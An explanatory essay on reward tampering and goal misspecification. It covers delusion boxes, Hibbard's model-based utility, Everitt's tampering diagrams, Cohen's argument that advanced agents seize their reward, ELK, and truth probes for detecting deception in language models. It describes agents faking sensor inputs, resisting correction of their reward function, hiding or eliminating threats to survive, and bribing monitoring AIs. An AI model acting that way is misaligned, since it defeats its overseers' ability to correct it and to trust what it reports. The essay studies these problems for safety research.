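Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it can earn honestly if there is one. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. If it behaves honestly, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. So

value of using the box ≥ P

value of not using it ≤ P · r + (1 − P)

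Using the box is certainly better when P > P · r + 1 − P, which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r)

| Average honest reward r | Probability above which the agent uses the box |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 |

An agent that does well through honest work gains less by switching, so it has to be surer that the box exists before it switches. The formula gives the highest threshold for P, because it assumes that honest work would earn the maximum in a world without a box. If honest work earns r whether or not the box exists, the agent switches as soon as P exceeds r, which lowers the threshold in the second row from 0.67 to 0.5.

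Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and their reasoning "arguments" because they don't consider them rigorous enough to be theorems and proofs. The algebra is sound, but they assume the agent has already explored enough to make P high enough for the argument to hold. They also expect, without proving it, that a learning agent will eventually behave like one that already knows its environment. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker covers only a knowledge-seeker that already knows its environment.

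Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that an agent with a perfect score would sit quietly, useless but harmless. In the second half of their paper, the world can also rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeker with a delusion box gets a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its program stays intact, so maximising reward amounts to surviving. They argue this for a simplified case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program whose reward is always 0. They are less sure about the goal-seeker, but suggest that it may first look for a safe state in which to use the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

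### Computing utility from the world model

Hibbard found a remedy by considering his own motives. While he was writing, he couldn't see or hear his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared whether they were happy. He had to judge their happiness by his mental model of them. A film on television could show him things that weren't happening, but it wouldn't change what he believed about the dogs.

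A model-based utility function works the same way, in two steps. The agent first finds the program q₀ that best explains its history h:

q₀ = the program q with the highest P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the agent's observations, given its actions, and |q| is the program's length. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The agent then averages utility over everything that might be going on inside the model:

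u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

Each z is one possible history of the model's hidden states, and u_q₀(h, z) is the utility if that history is true. The agent uses the resulting u(h) in its usual look-ahead.

The assistant once estimated an 83% chance that the user had an infection. If the utility is 1 when the user has no infection and 0 otherwise, then u(h) = 0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × 0 = 0.17. Suppose the assistant considers making the band report a normal pulse. Its model includes the effects of its own actions, so it predicts that the altered band will show a normal pulse whether or not the user is ill. Because this reading is equally likely either way, it doesn't change the probability of infection, and u(h) stays at 0.17.

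This works only if the utility can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. Otherwise, as Hibbard points out, the agent couldn't take into account that it had blocked its own view.

### Hibbard's Boolean example

So far, the agent has no reason to fake its readings, but it also has no reason to keep them honest. Hibbard's main example supplies one. Its world consists of three variables, s, r and v, each of which is either true or false. At every step:

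- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise, except that there is a 1% chance of the opposite result;
- r takes the previous value of s;
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent normally observes the environment variables s and v, but never r. At each step it sets four true-or-false actions, a, b, c and d. Action a is its guess at r, "the environment variable that is not observed", and the utility is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. Setting b to true switches on the delusion box, so the agent observes the values it chose for c and d instead of s and v.

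When the 1% reversal doesn't happen, the world goes round a cycle of seven states, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (observed) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v (observed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(There is also a state with all three variables false, which persists until a reversal ends it.)

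The agent starts with a training period in which it only learns the world's rules. It can infer that there is a hidden variable because two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a cycle of seven. It can also experiment with the box. If it turns b on for a few steps and then off, the observations usually resume where the cycle would have been without the interruption, so something hidden must have kept cycling while b was on. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidate sets of rules of the simplest form that could produce the cycle, and only the true rules fitted.

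After training, the agent matches "the environment variable that is not observed" to r in its model and tries to guess it. Because r copies the previous value of s, an agent that saw s one step ago knows r exactly and scores 1 every time. If the agent turns on the box and leaves it on, it has to extrapolate from its last clear view without seeing the reversals. The rules imply that its guesses are then about 96% accurate after 7 blind steps, 72% after 70 and 51% after 350, which is barely better than chance. The agent gains nothing in return, because the fake observations change neither its guess nor r. It therefore keeps b false, which Hibbard proves as a proposition.

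In the second example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent does observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent has to predict it one step ahead. With unaltered observations, the agent is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average score is 3.5/4 = 0.875. With the box on, the average falls to 0.5.

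### Limits of the remedy

Hibbard says he has demonstrated the approach by examples but hasn't proved it for any broad class of agents. In both examples, the agent's actions have no effect on s, r or v, which is an important omission. The agent can guess the hidden variable but can't change it, whereas the health assistant is supposed to change the user's health.

The agent's incentive to observe also depends on the noise. If the 1% chance were zero, an agent that had learned the rules could predict r forever with its senses blocked and would do equally well with b on or off. No human body is that predictable, but a milder version could easily arise. Information is useful to the agent only if it might change what the agent does, so an assistant that would recommend a daily walk whatever the band reported has no reason to keep the band working. Its user may still want accurate readings, if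 only to check on the assistant.

The remedy also depends on the agent having an accurate model. The fake pulse gained nothing because the model represented it as fake. Suppose the assistant notices that the recorded pulse falls whenever the user loosens the strap. If it has learned that a loose strap lowers only the reading, it gains nothing by recommending one, but if it has wrongly learned that a loose strap lowers the pulse itself, it will recommend loose straps. Hibbard argues only that the agent will very probably learn the right model, even in the Boolean world, where it had a long training period and a box that followed a simple rule without exceptions. A run of coincidences could still make a wrong model look better.

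The examples also assume that the designer's description matches a variable in the model. Exactly one variable fits "not observed" because Hibbard built the world that way. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), restates the result under the same assumption.

Hibbard also considers whether the agent might rewrite its utility function into one that delusion would satisfy. He proves that it won't, because it judges every proposed change by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a definite gain and that the environment can't read or alter its program. Ring and Orseau drop the assumption about the environment when they consider survival.

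### Tampering with the reward function

Causal diagrams give a more general way to check whether a design rewards cheating. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, however capable the agent is, but it can't prove that one exists.

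Reward tampering takes two forms. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, for example by changing the weight on steps in a fitness formula, or with the function's inputs, as with a delusion box.

In an example of the first type, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks in the goal area, but the reward function starts out reversed and rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The grid also has two tiles that let the agent change the function, one for the value of rocks and one for the value of diamonds.

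A standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at step t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step. Its actions can affect future reward functions, so it can increase its total reward by changing those functions. The simplest fix is for the agent at step k to judge all future states by its current reward function, and so maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

This removes one incentive to tamper but can leave another. If the reward function changes, the agent will then pursue a different goal, which is bad by the standard of the current function. An agent that takes this into account will try to prevent any change to the function, including a correction. The designer can avoid this by making the agent plan as if it would keep pursuing its present goal even if the function changed. The table compares these designs with two in which the agent tries to learn the right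 function from the user.

| What the agent maximises | What the best policy does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it receives | Makes both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both |
| Its present reward function, allowing for later changes of goal | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Its present reward function, ignoring later changes of goal | Lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |
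| The reward function the user intends, which it has to infer | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
| The reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | Works out that this function rewards diamonds, and collects them |

An agent that protects its current reward function never cheats, but it makes the designer's mistake permanent. If the weights were wrong from the start, as in the fitness reward, an agent that plans without considering that its goal might change is much better, because the designer can still correct the weights. But that agent won't protect its reward function from accidents or from a stranger who edits it.

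An agent that infers the user's intentions can plan for corrections it hasn't yet received. It never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify how the user's words and actions depend on what the user wants. If that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent may also go too far because of its incentive to learn more, and Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcibly interrogates the user. The design based on a safe policy doesn't require the designer to specify how users behave, but the agent may ignore a genuine correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy.

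All these results assume that the reward function, or the user's feedback, affects the world only through the agent's actions. Real products could easily break this assumption. For example, if other people can read the agent's goals, the agent may have a reason to change those goals to look more cooperative.

### Tampering with the reward function's inputs

In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares and can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with pictures and then standing in the goal area. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing how the agent's observations relate to the relevant facts, beyond what the designer intended. A robot also changes what it observes when it turns its head, but this isn't input tampering because the designer intended it.

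By this definition, moving the step counter to the dog's collar is input tampering, but persuading the user to sleep for sixteen hours is not, because the reading would be accurate and only the formula would be wrong. Preventing all tampering would therefore stop the agent from moving the counter but not from persuading the user to sleep that long.

Corrupting observations that an agent also uses for planning makes its plans worse. The assistant needs the step counter for little except its reward, so it loses almost nothing by using the dog trick. Giving the reward function a separate sensor from the agent's therefore strengthens the incentive to tamper, which may surprise a designer who added the sensor as a safeguard.

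Everitt and colleagues interpret Hibbard's proposal as computing reward from the same beliefs the agent uses to plan. The reward becomes R(Bₜ; Θ), where Bₜ is the model's summary of the history so far. They show that the agent then has no incentive to alter its model, provided it plans as if the model would stay the same, the reward function is fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

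This solves input tampering only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence that the user is healthy as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first model would encourage the opposite of what it did before. A function that misinterprets only a few unusual beliefs is also dangerous, because the agent can increase its reward by getting into those belief states.

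The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. In the grid they probably will, because the agent can clear the pictures off its lens, and the model has to track the real diamonds to predict what the agent would then see. Likewise, representing the user's true pulse behind a hacked band helps a model trained only to predict readings if the band might report accurately again, or if another sensor might show the difference. If neither could happen, the true pulse would not affect any prediction, and the model could drop it.

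### Would an advanced agent take control of its reward?

In Hibbard's examples, the designer writes down the goal and the agent only has to find the matching part of its model. Many agents, however, have to learn the goal from the reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such an agent can never be sure whether a reward indicates something good in the world or is itself the goal.

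Michael Cohen explained their main example in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

- reward equals the number on the box;
- reward equals the number the camera sees.

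The agent's reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit all the evidence as long as nothing comes between the camera and the box. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent concludes that its reward depends on what the camera sees. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

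The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen defends in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when information is worth its cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis about the box and against the one about the camera.
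4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, such as taking control of the reward, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent, such as humanity, if winning is possible.

This example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step honestly and thinks there is a 1% chance that the camera image determines its reward, in which case it could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera. Testing this means giving up ten steps of reward, or 8 in total. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 for each remaining step, so the test is worthwhile if the agent cares about more than 4,000 steps. At one step a minute, that is less than three days. An agent that cares only about the next hour would never run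 the test, and an agent that put the chance at one in a billion would run it only if it planned at least about 76,000 years ahead.

The drastic part of the conclusion follows from the agent never being satisfied. Once it controls the camera, it can still reduce the chance of losing control from one in a million to one in ten million, and using energy on defences doesn't reduce its reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for energy that could leave people without enough to grow food. This is close to Ring and Orseau's result about survival, except that here the agent has to discover for itself that it can tamper with its inputs.

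Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" to mean able to take over the world, which makes the sixth assumption true almost by definition. He estimates a 10% chance that every such agent built by people who aren't trying to avoid the problem will break at least one assumption, and he calls this figure optimistic. The estimate is his own judgement, and the assumptions about bias and about how little the agent loses by testing depend heavily on how people build and use the agent.

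### Replies to the argument

The assumption about bias fails for a program that has only ever played chess. Cohen agrees that, for such a program, "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess games. But the health assistant's model already has to include the wristband to make sense of the readings, so the hypothesis that the band's output is what counts adds very little complexity.

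Alex Turner and others object that agents trained with rewards don't necessarily want reward. The interviewer compares training to breeding dogs. A breeder can keep choosing the best performer from each litter without any dog learning that there is a breeder. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out what earns points in each new game and then pursue that. He says an agent that gets high rewards in a wide range of environments must likewise be able to find out what leads to reward and pursue it.

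This shows that the agent needs the ability, but not what it will use the ability for. Many people can work out how to score points in any game without wanting to maximise points elsewhere. Cohen would answer that people have innate drives as well as learned ones, so they are weak evidence about an agent that learns only from reward. This reply is strongest for the kind of agent Silver and Sutton propose, and weaker for a language model.

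A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) supports part of Cohen's case. It concerns two goals that call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere. If training may produce any capable agent that does well on the intended goal in training, then it may produce one that pursues the other goal. The box and the camera give such a pair of goals if nothing ever comes between them in training. But the lemma doesn't show that the agent is likely to pursue the wrong goal. That likelihood still depends on the agent's bias, as in the third assumption.

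The designer could hold up the paper during training and press a button to tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen answers that the agent can change its hypothesis to "reward equals the number the camera sees, except when someone presses the button". Each correction makes the camera hypothesis a little more complicated, but not the box hypothesis. With enough corrections, the agent might disregard the camera hypothesis, and Cohen would like someone to find out whether this can work.

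Other AI systems could watch the agent, much as a second program might review the health assistant's plans. Cohen doubts that these systems would help if they also learn their goals from rewards. A more capable agent could offer them maximum reward forever in exchange for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs that avoid the problem by breaking an assumption, but they have concerns about each. With a short planning horizon, experiments aren't worthwhile for the agent, but it can't pursue long-term goals. An agent that imitates people has no reason to seize its reward, but it may not become much more capable than they are. Cohen has also designed an agent that is pessimistic about unfamiliar possibilities, which breaks the second assumption, and one that works in a sealed room with its operator, which breaks the fifth. In the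 sealed-room design, the episode ends if anything threatens the seal, so the agent can't earn more reward by affecting the outside world.

Cohen also rejects Everitt and colleagues' solution to input tampering. He says it works only in a known environment, so designers would have to write a perfect world model by hand. This seems too strong, because Hibbard's agent learns its model and still doesn't tamper with its inputs. Cohen's argument applies to agents that treat some observations as evidence about their goal, since those agents have a reason to fake them. If the designer defines the goal in terms of part of the agent's world model, the agent has no such observations. But if the agent has to learn from labels or rewards which part the designer meant, it can be unsure whether "healthy" refers to the user's body or to whatever makes people apply the label.

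## Tying the goal to the thing and not to its appearance

An agent can be wrong about what "healthy" refers to without tampering with anything, because examples don't show which of their features the teacher has in mind. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, contains the usual illustration. A teacher who wants an AI to do tasks involving strawberries shows it objects through a webcam and says which are strawberries.

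The AI receives only pixels. The teacher means that a strawberry is among the causes of the image, but the rule "images like this one are strawberries" fits the lesson equally well. If the AI learns what the teacher meant, it has a causal goal concept, which is a goal about the thing that causes certain observations. If it instead learns the rule about images, it has a sensory goal concept, which it can satisfy by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam. The same problem arises when the goal is to cure cancer and the examples are webcam images of healthy patients.

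The agent in Hibbard's Boolean example had a causal goal because its designer could describe the hidden variable in a phrase that fitted nothing else. Nobody can describe a strawberry that precisely to an agent that hasn't yet learned its model, so the designer has to rely on the examples to identify it.

### Everything that goes into a label

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* adds a second person to the lesson. The first person puts objects on a pedestal in front of the webcam. The second watches and presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry. Each press is the last event in a chain:

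farm → strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → observer sees it → observer judges it to be a strawberry → button

The teachers want the AI's goal to be about the fruit, but the AI could attach its goal to any of these links. The later links fit the labels better because they include the teachers' mistakes. Suppose that, out of 1,000 examples, ten are plastic strawberries that fool the observer, and in two others her hand slips and she labels a scarf as a strawberry. "It is a strawberry" then matches 988 of the labels, "she thinks it is a strawberry" matches 998, and "something presses the button" matches all 1,000.

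So for an AI that understands people well enough, a concept about the button fits the examples best. More examples won't help if the mistakes continue at the same rate. Experiments make the problem worse, as they did with Cohen's box and camera, because the AI gets a positive label whenever it presses the button itself.

The problem may also appear late. An AI that understands fruit but not people will probably learn a concept about fruit, and its designers will see the behaviour they wanted. It can learn the better-fitting concepts only once it learns how people judge things. For the health assistant, the chain might run from the user's arteries to a pulse reading, then to a doctor who enters "healthy" in a record. An assistant that learned the last link would try to get "healthy" entered in the record.

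### Hibbard's proposal to reward human happiness

One of the first detailed arguments about this problem concerned an idea Hibbard published in 2001. He wanted machines to have "unconditional love for all humans" (quoted in Yudkowsky's 2006 message to the SL4 mailing list). Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this ability into more complex machines as their source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when people were unhappy. The machines would also learn to predict future human happiness and value the happiness they predicted.

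In 2003 Yudkowsky objected that a euphoria drug would satisfy this goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent machine has a world model and doesn't just react to one face after another. Its model would connect human happiness with family life, enough food, freedom and friends, so it would promote those. A baby's love for its mother likewise starts with warmth and milk and grows richer as the baby learns about her. Hibbard added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

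Hibbard's example of his wife counts against the proposal, because a good model of what causes happy voices will include tape recordings. Hibbard rejects the recording because he cares about his wife, but the machine's reward covers only the sound. His later example of the dogs in the kitchen supplies the missing element, since there he judged the dogs' happiness from his mental model of them.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter. He asked whether a superintelligence built this way would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard first replied (2006) that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and such pictures would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that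 the machine was both clever enough to control the galaxy and too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any program can tell that two images differ by comparing their pixels, but nothing in the pixels determines whether a smiley counts as a smile. He illustrated this with a story he tells at length in *Magical Categories* (2008), which may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It correctly classified another 100 photographs, then did no better than chance in the army's own tests. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A far larger network could have made the same mistake with the same photographs.

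Many different classifications can fit the same labeled examples. There are 2³ = 8 possible black-and-white images with three pixels, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels five of the images, 2³ = 8 classifications still agree with every label, and any given unlabeled image counts as a smile in half of them. *Magical Categories* makes the same calculation for images 256 pixels square. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images, and the number of classifications is 2 raised to that number. Which classification the learner adopts therefore depends mostly on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some concepts over others.

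Hibbard's fuller reply (2006) appealed to agreement among people. Humans classify most things alike, and hardly anybody would call a molecular smiley a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications will learn to classify as they do. This idea was part of his 2004 revision, which replaced the hard-wired recogniser with a process that would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. A second process would learn behaviour, and would be rewarded for the happiness that the first recognised. He also wanted the machine to count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. It would average happiness across people, so that it gained nothing by changing their number.

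Yudkowsky thought the revision had the same fault, because the machine could produce the appearance of agreement. It could manufacture things that say "Yes, that's happiness!" about whatever is easiest to make. A recogniser that matched Hibbard's own judgement of every smile would fail in another way. It would tie the goal to real human faces, but a smile is only a sign of happiness, and the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

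Hibbard was right about what machines can recognise. Current AI models easily tell a smiley from a human face and can explain why a forced grin isn't happiness. But in the 2001 design, that knowledge belongs to the world model, while the reward comes from the recogniser. The two assumptions Hibbard called contradictory are therefore compatible. An agent could know that its smileys aren't happy people and still be rewarded for them, just as someone can know that a sweetener isn't sugar and still enjoy the taste.

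Hibbard later published a note called *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes judging outcomes by the values people held at a different time. If those are the values they held before the agent acted, the agent gains nothing by changing people, which would rule out the permanent smiles.

### The pointers problem

A designer who gives up on faces might define the goal as whatever people mean by happiness or health. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that even this may fail to pick anything out, because people's values are about the contents of their own world models. He considers an idealised person who chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

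a = arg maxₐ E_person[ u(X) | do(a) ]

X stands for the variables in the person's model, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. Most of these are latent. E_person is the expectation under the person's own model, and do(a) means that the person takes action a. To help the person, an AI has to make u(X) high, but X belongs to the person's model and not to the AI's.

The person cares about the true values of X, not their own estimates of them. Yet some of these variables may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the real happiness of ghosts. Similarly, a user of the health assistant might want a juice diet to rid their body of "toxins" that no good model of the body contains. If the assistant uses the user's model, it will recommend the juice, but if it uses its own model, the goal has no input. The assistant may guess that the user wants to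 feel less tired, but it would then be pursuing a different goal from the one the user gave it.

Several ways of learning what somebody values run into this difficulty:

- The AI can show the person pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. Few pictures of a world with a hidden genocide will show it, so the AI may learn to keep mass graves out of the news.
- The AI can describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank those. The person then has to predict the consequences, and their model may be too poor to do so.
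- The AI can watch what the person chooses. This reveals nothing about how much they value the happiness of people whom their choices will never affect.

Wentworth thinks some concepts, such as "tree", differ from "ghost". Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you something about the others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice them. "Blocked artery" is probably like "tree" in this respect. "Health" is harder to classify, because it combines facts about arteries with opinions about what sort of life is worth having. The next section develops this argument using the idea of natural latents.

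### The diamond and the camera

Even when the agent's model contains what the person cares about, the designer still has to extract that information. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor takes in a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the video the camera would then record. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them.

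Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the diamond. The video looks perfect, but the predictor probably had to represent the screen and the theft to predict it correctly. If people could find out from the predictor whether the diamond is still there, they could reject the sequence without understanding the trick.

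So the designers add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. They train it on simple cases, in which people are sure of the answers, and hope that it will also answer correctly in harder ones. Let z be the predictor's internal state, v(z) the video it predicts, and H(v) what a person would conclude from video v. Two reporters could result:

direct translator: answer = T(z)

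human simulator: answer = H(v(z))

The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's position and returns the matching phrase. The human simulator uses only the video to work out what a viewer would believe. Both give the right answer whenever people can see what is happening, so they score equally well in training. When the screen hides the theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

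If the people who label the data make any mistakes, the simulator scores better, for the same reason that the button beat the strawberry. A health assistant with a simulator would report what a doctor would conclude from the band's readings, even if its own model had good evidence of a disease that the doctor would miss.

### Examples that separate the thing from its appearance

An obvious remedy is to include cases in which the thing and its appearance differ. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other viewers, and then label what actually happened. If the operator exploits a camera flaw that the viewers haven't considered, they will see nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the viewers will therefore give the wrong answer, unlike the direct translator.

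This rules out the simplest simulator but not a more thorough one. A reporter that checked for all hundred flaws would get every such case right but still miss a trick that depended on physics unknown to any human. The designers can use AI assistants to improve the operator's understanding, so that the operator can recognize more tricks. But learning everything the predictor knows in a form that people understand may take much more computing than training the predictor.

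Such cases would still help the health assistant's designer a lot. The designer could collect records of people whose band readings were normal but whose blood tests showed disease, and label those people ill. These labels would rule out the mistake of taking "healthy" to mean "normal readings", but not the mistake of taking it to mean "normal readings and a normal blood test". Most of the damage today's assistants could do probably comes from the first mistake.

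Arbital describes two other ways to use examples. A conservative agent would stay as close as possible to the positive ones. If the teacher's strawberries all came from one supermarket, the agent would buy the same brand at the same shop. It would avoid plastic fruit, but it would also miss any better way of getting strawberries. Alternatively, the agent could notice that several concepts fit the examples and ask which one the teacher meant. It would have to describe the alternatives when asking, because if it simply tried a plastic strawberry that fools the observer, the strawberry would get a positive label.

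### Choosing among the causes

A designer can also try to build in a preference for the right concept among those that fit the training data. Christiano and colleagues first consider penalising complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole human view of the world, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so the penalty should favour the translator. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's model moves further from human ideas, and at some point the simulator becomes simpler.

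Another possibility is to penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, since the predictor computes the video last and should compute the diamond's position earlier. This can fail if a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. To avoid the penalty, the reporter can rely on what viewers will believe and answer "safe".

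The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. One winning idea was to require continuity. Suppose the thief's screen takes one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. What really happens hardly changes from one attempt to the next, but a viewer's conclusion suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The designer could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because adding the word "not" changes the state very little but changes the meaning completely.

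ARC rejects a method as soon as somebody can describe one plausible case in which it fails. That standard is sensible for an AI that might be much cleverer than its designers, but failing it doesn't make a method useless. Christiano and colleagues expect even some of the simplest methods to be useful in practice.

ARC's later approach starts from a correlation between sensors. Christiano (2022), in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, explains it with the game of life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. In this game a "glider", a pattern of five live cells, can travel diagonally across empty space. Some scientists can see only two cells, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is on 0.1% of the time. If they were independent, B would come on 100 steps after A in about 0.0001% of steps, but this happens in 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists then:

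1. train a model that predicts the two sensors;
2. search the model's calculations for an explanation of the extra coincidences, which turns out to be that five particular cells sometimes appear and cross from A to B with nothing in the way;
3. check in each new case whether those events happened in the model, and flag the case if they didn't.

In the vault, the normal explanation for a video showing a diamond is that a diamond is there. If the prediction that the video will show a diamond doesn't depend on that explanation in a new case, something else is producing the picture. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes this use of the idea.

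As it stands, the method flags too much. If gliders usually form by chance, the explanation includes how they form, so the check would also flag a real glider that came from a machine. Christiano suggests looking instead for the latest common cause of both sensors' readings, which is the glider on its way past A and not the events that created it. He isn't sure that this will work. For the health assistant, this would mean looking for the latest common cause of the pulse readings and the blood tests, which should be something in the user's body. But if both sets of results reach the assistant only through one doctor's notes, the latest common cause is the doctor and not anything in the user's body.

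### Reading the concept out of a trained network

These proposals all assume that the agent's model contains the right concept in a usable form. Researchers can look for one in language models. As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. If h is the list for one statement, the simplest way to look for a representation of truth is to compute

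d = (average h for true statements) − (average h for false statements)

and to score a new statement by how far its h lies in the direction d. A rule like this that reads something out of activations is called a probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* takes h at the end of the statement, as earlier studies did, because by then the network has drawn on all of it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also describes the main test of such a direction, which is whether it works on a task that played no part in finding it.

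An experiment in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reproduces the strawberry problem almost exactly. The paper re-examines probes by Marks and Tegmark, who reported a truth direction in 2023. The rules "it is true" and "the first number is larger" always agree on statements such as "fifty is larger than thirty" and always disagree on statements with "smaller than". A probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model, where guessing would score 0.5, so it had mostly learned the wrong rule. The corresponding probe in a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55. As a designer would hope, probes trained on both kinds of statement also worked on a completely different task, translations between Spanish and English. They scored 0.97 there in both models, while a rule based only on wording scored 0.49.

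The same thing happens with honesty. When a model answers honestly, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on honest contexts can't distinguish the two. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), when the model deceives, such probes still detect the true answer in the network's middle layers but give the opposite answer in later layers. The recommended remedy is again to train on both honest and deceptive examples.

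Some evidence also suggests that networks represent what people believe separately from what is true, which is the difference between the two reporters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted one probe to whether a statement is true and another to whether people of a past era believed it. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so a statement's score on one barely predicts its score on the other. A designer could then choose between them. According to the study, however, truth probes may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is.

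Truth directions can be quite stable. *Social Priors* (2026) found one in the language model Qwen3-32B and used it unchanged in each of 15 models on 200 new statements. A random true statement outscored a random false one between 94% and 100% of the time. But when the threshold was set to let through only 1% of the false statements, just half of the true ones passed in the median model.

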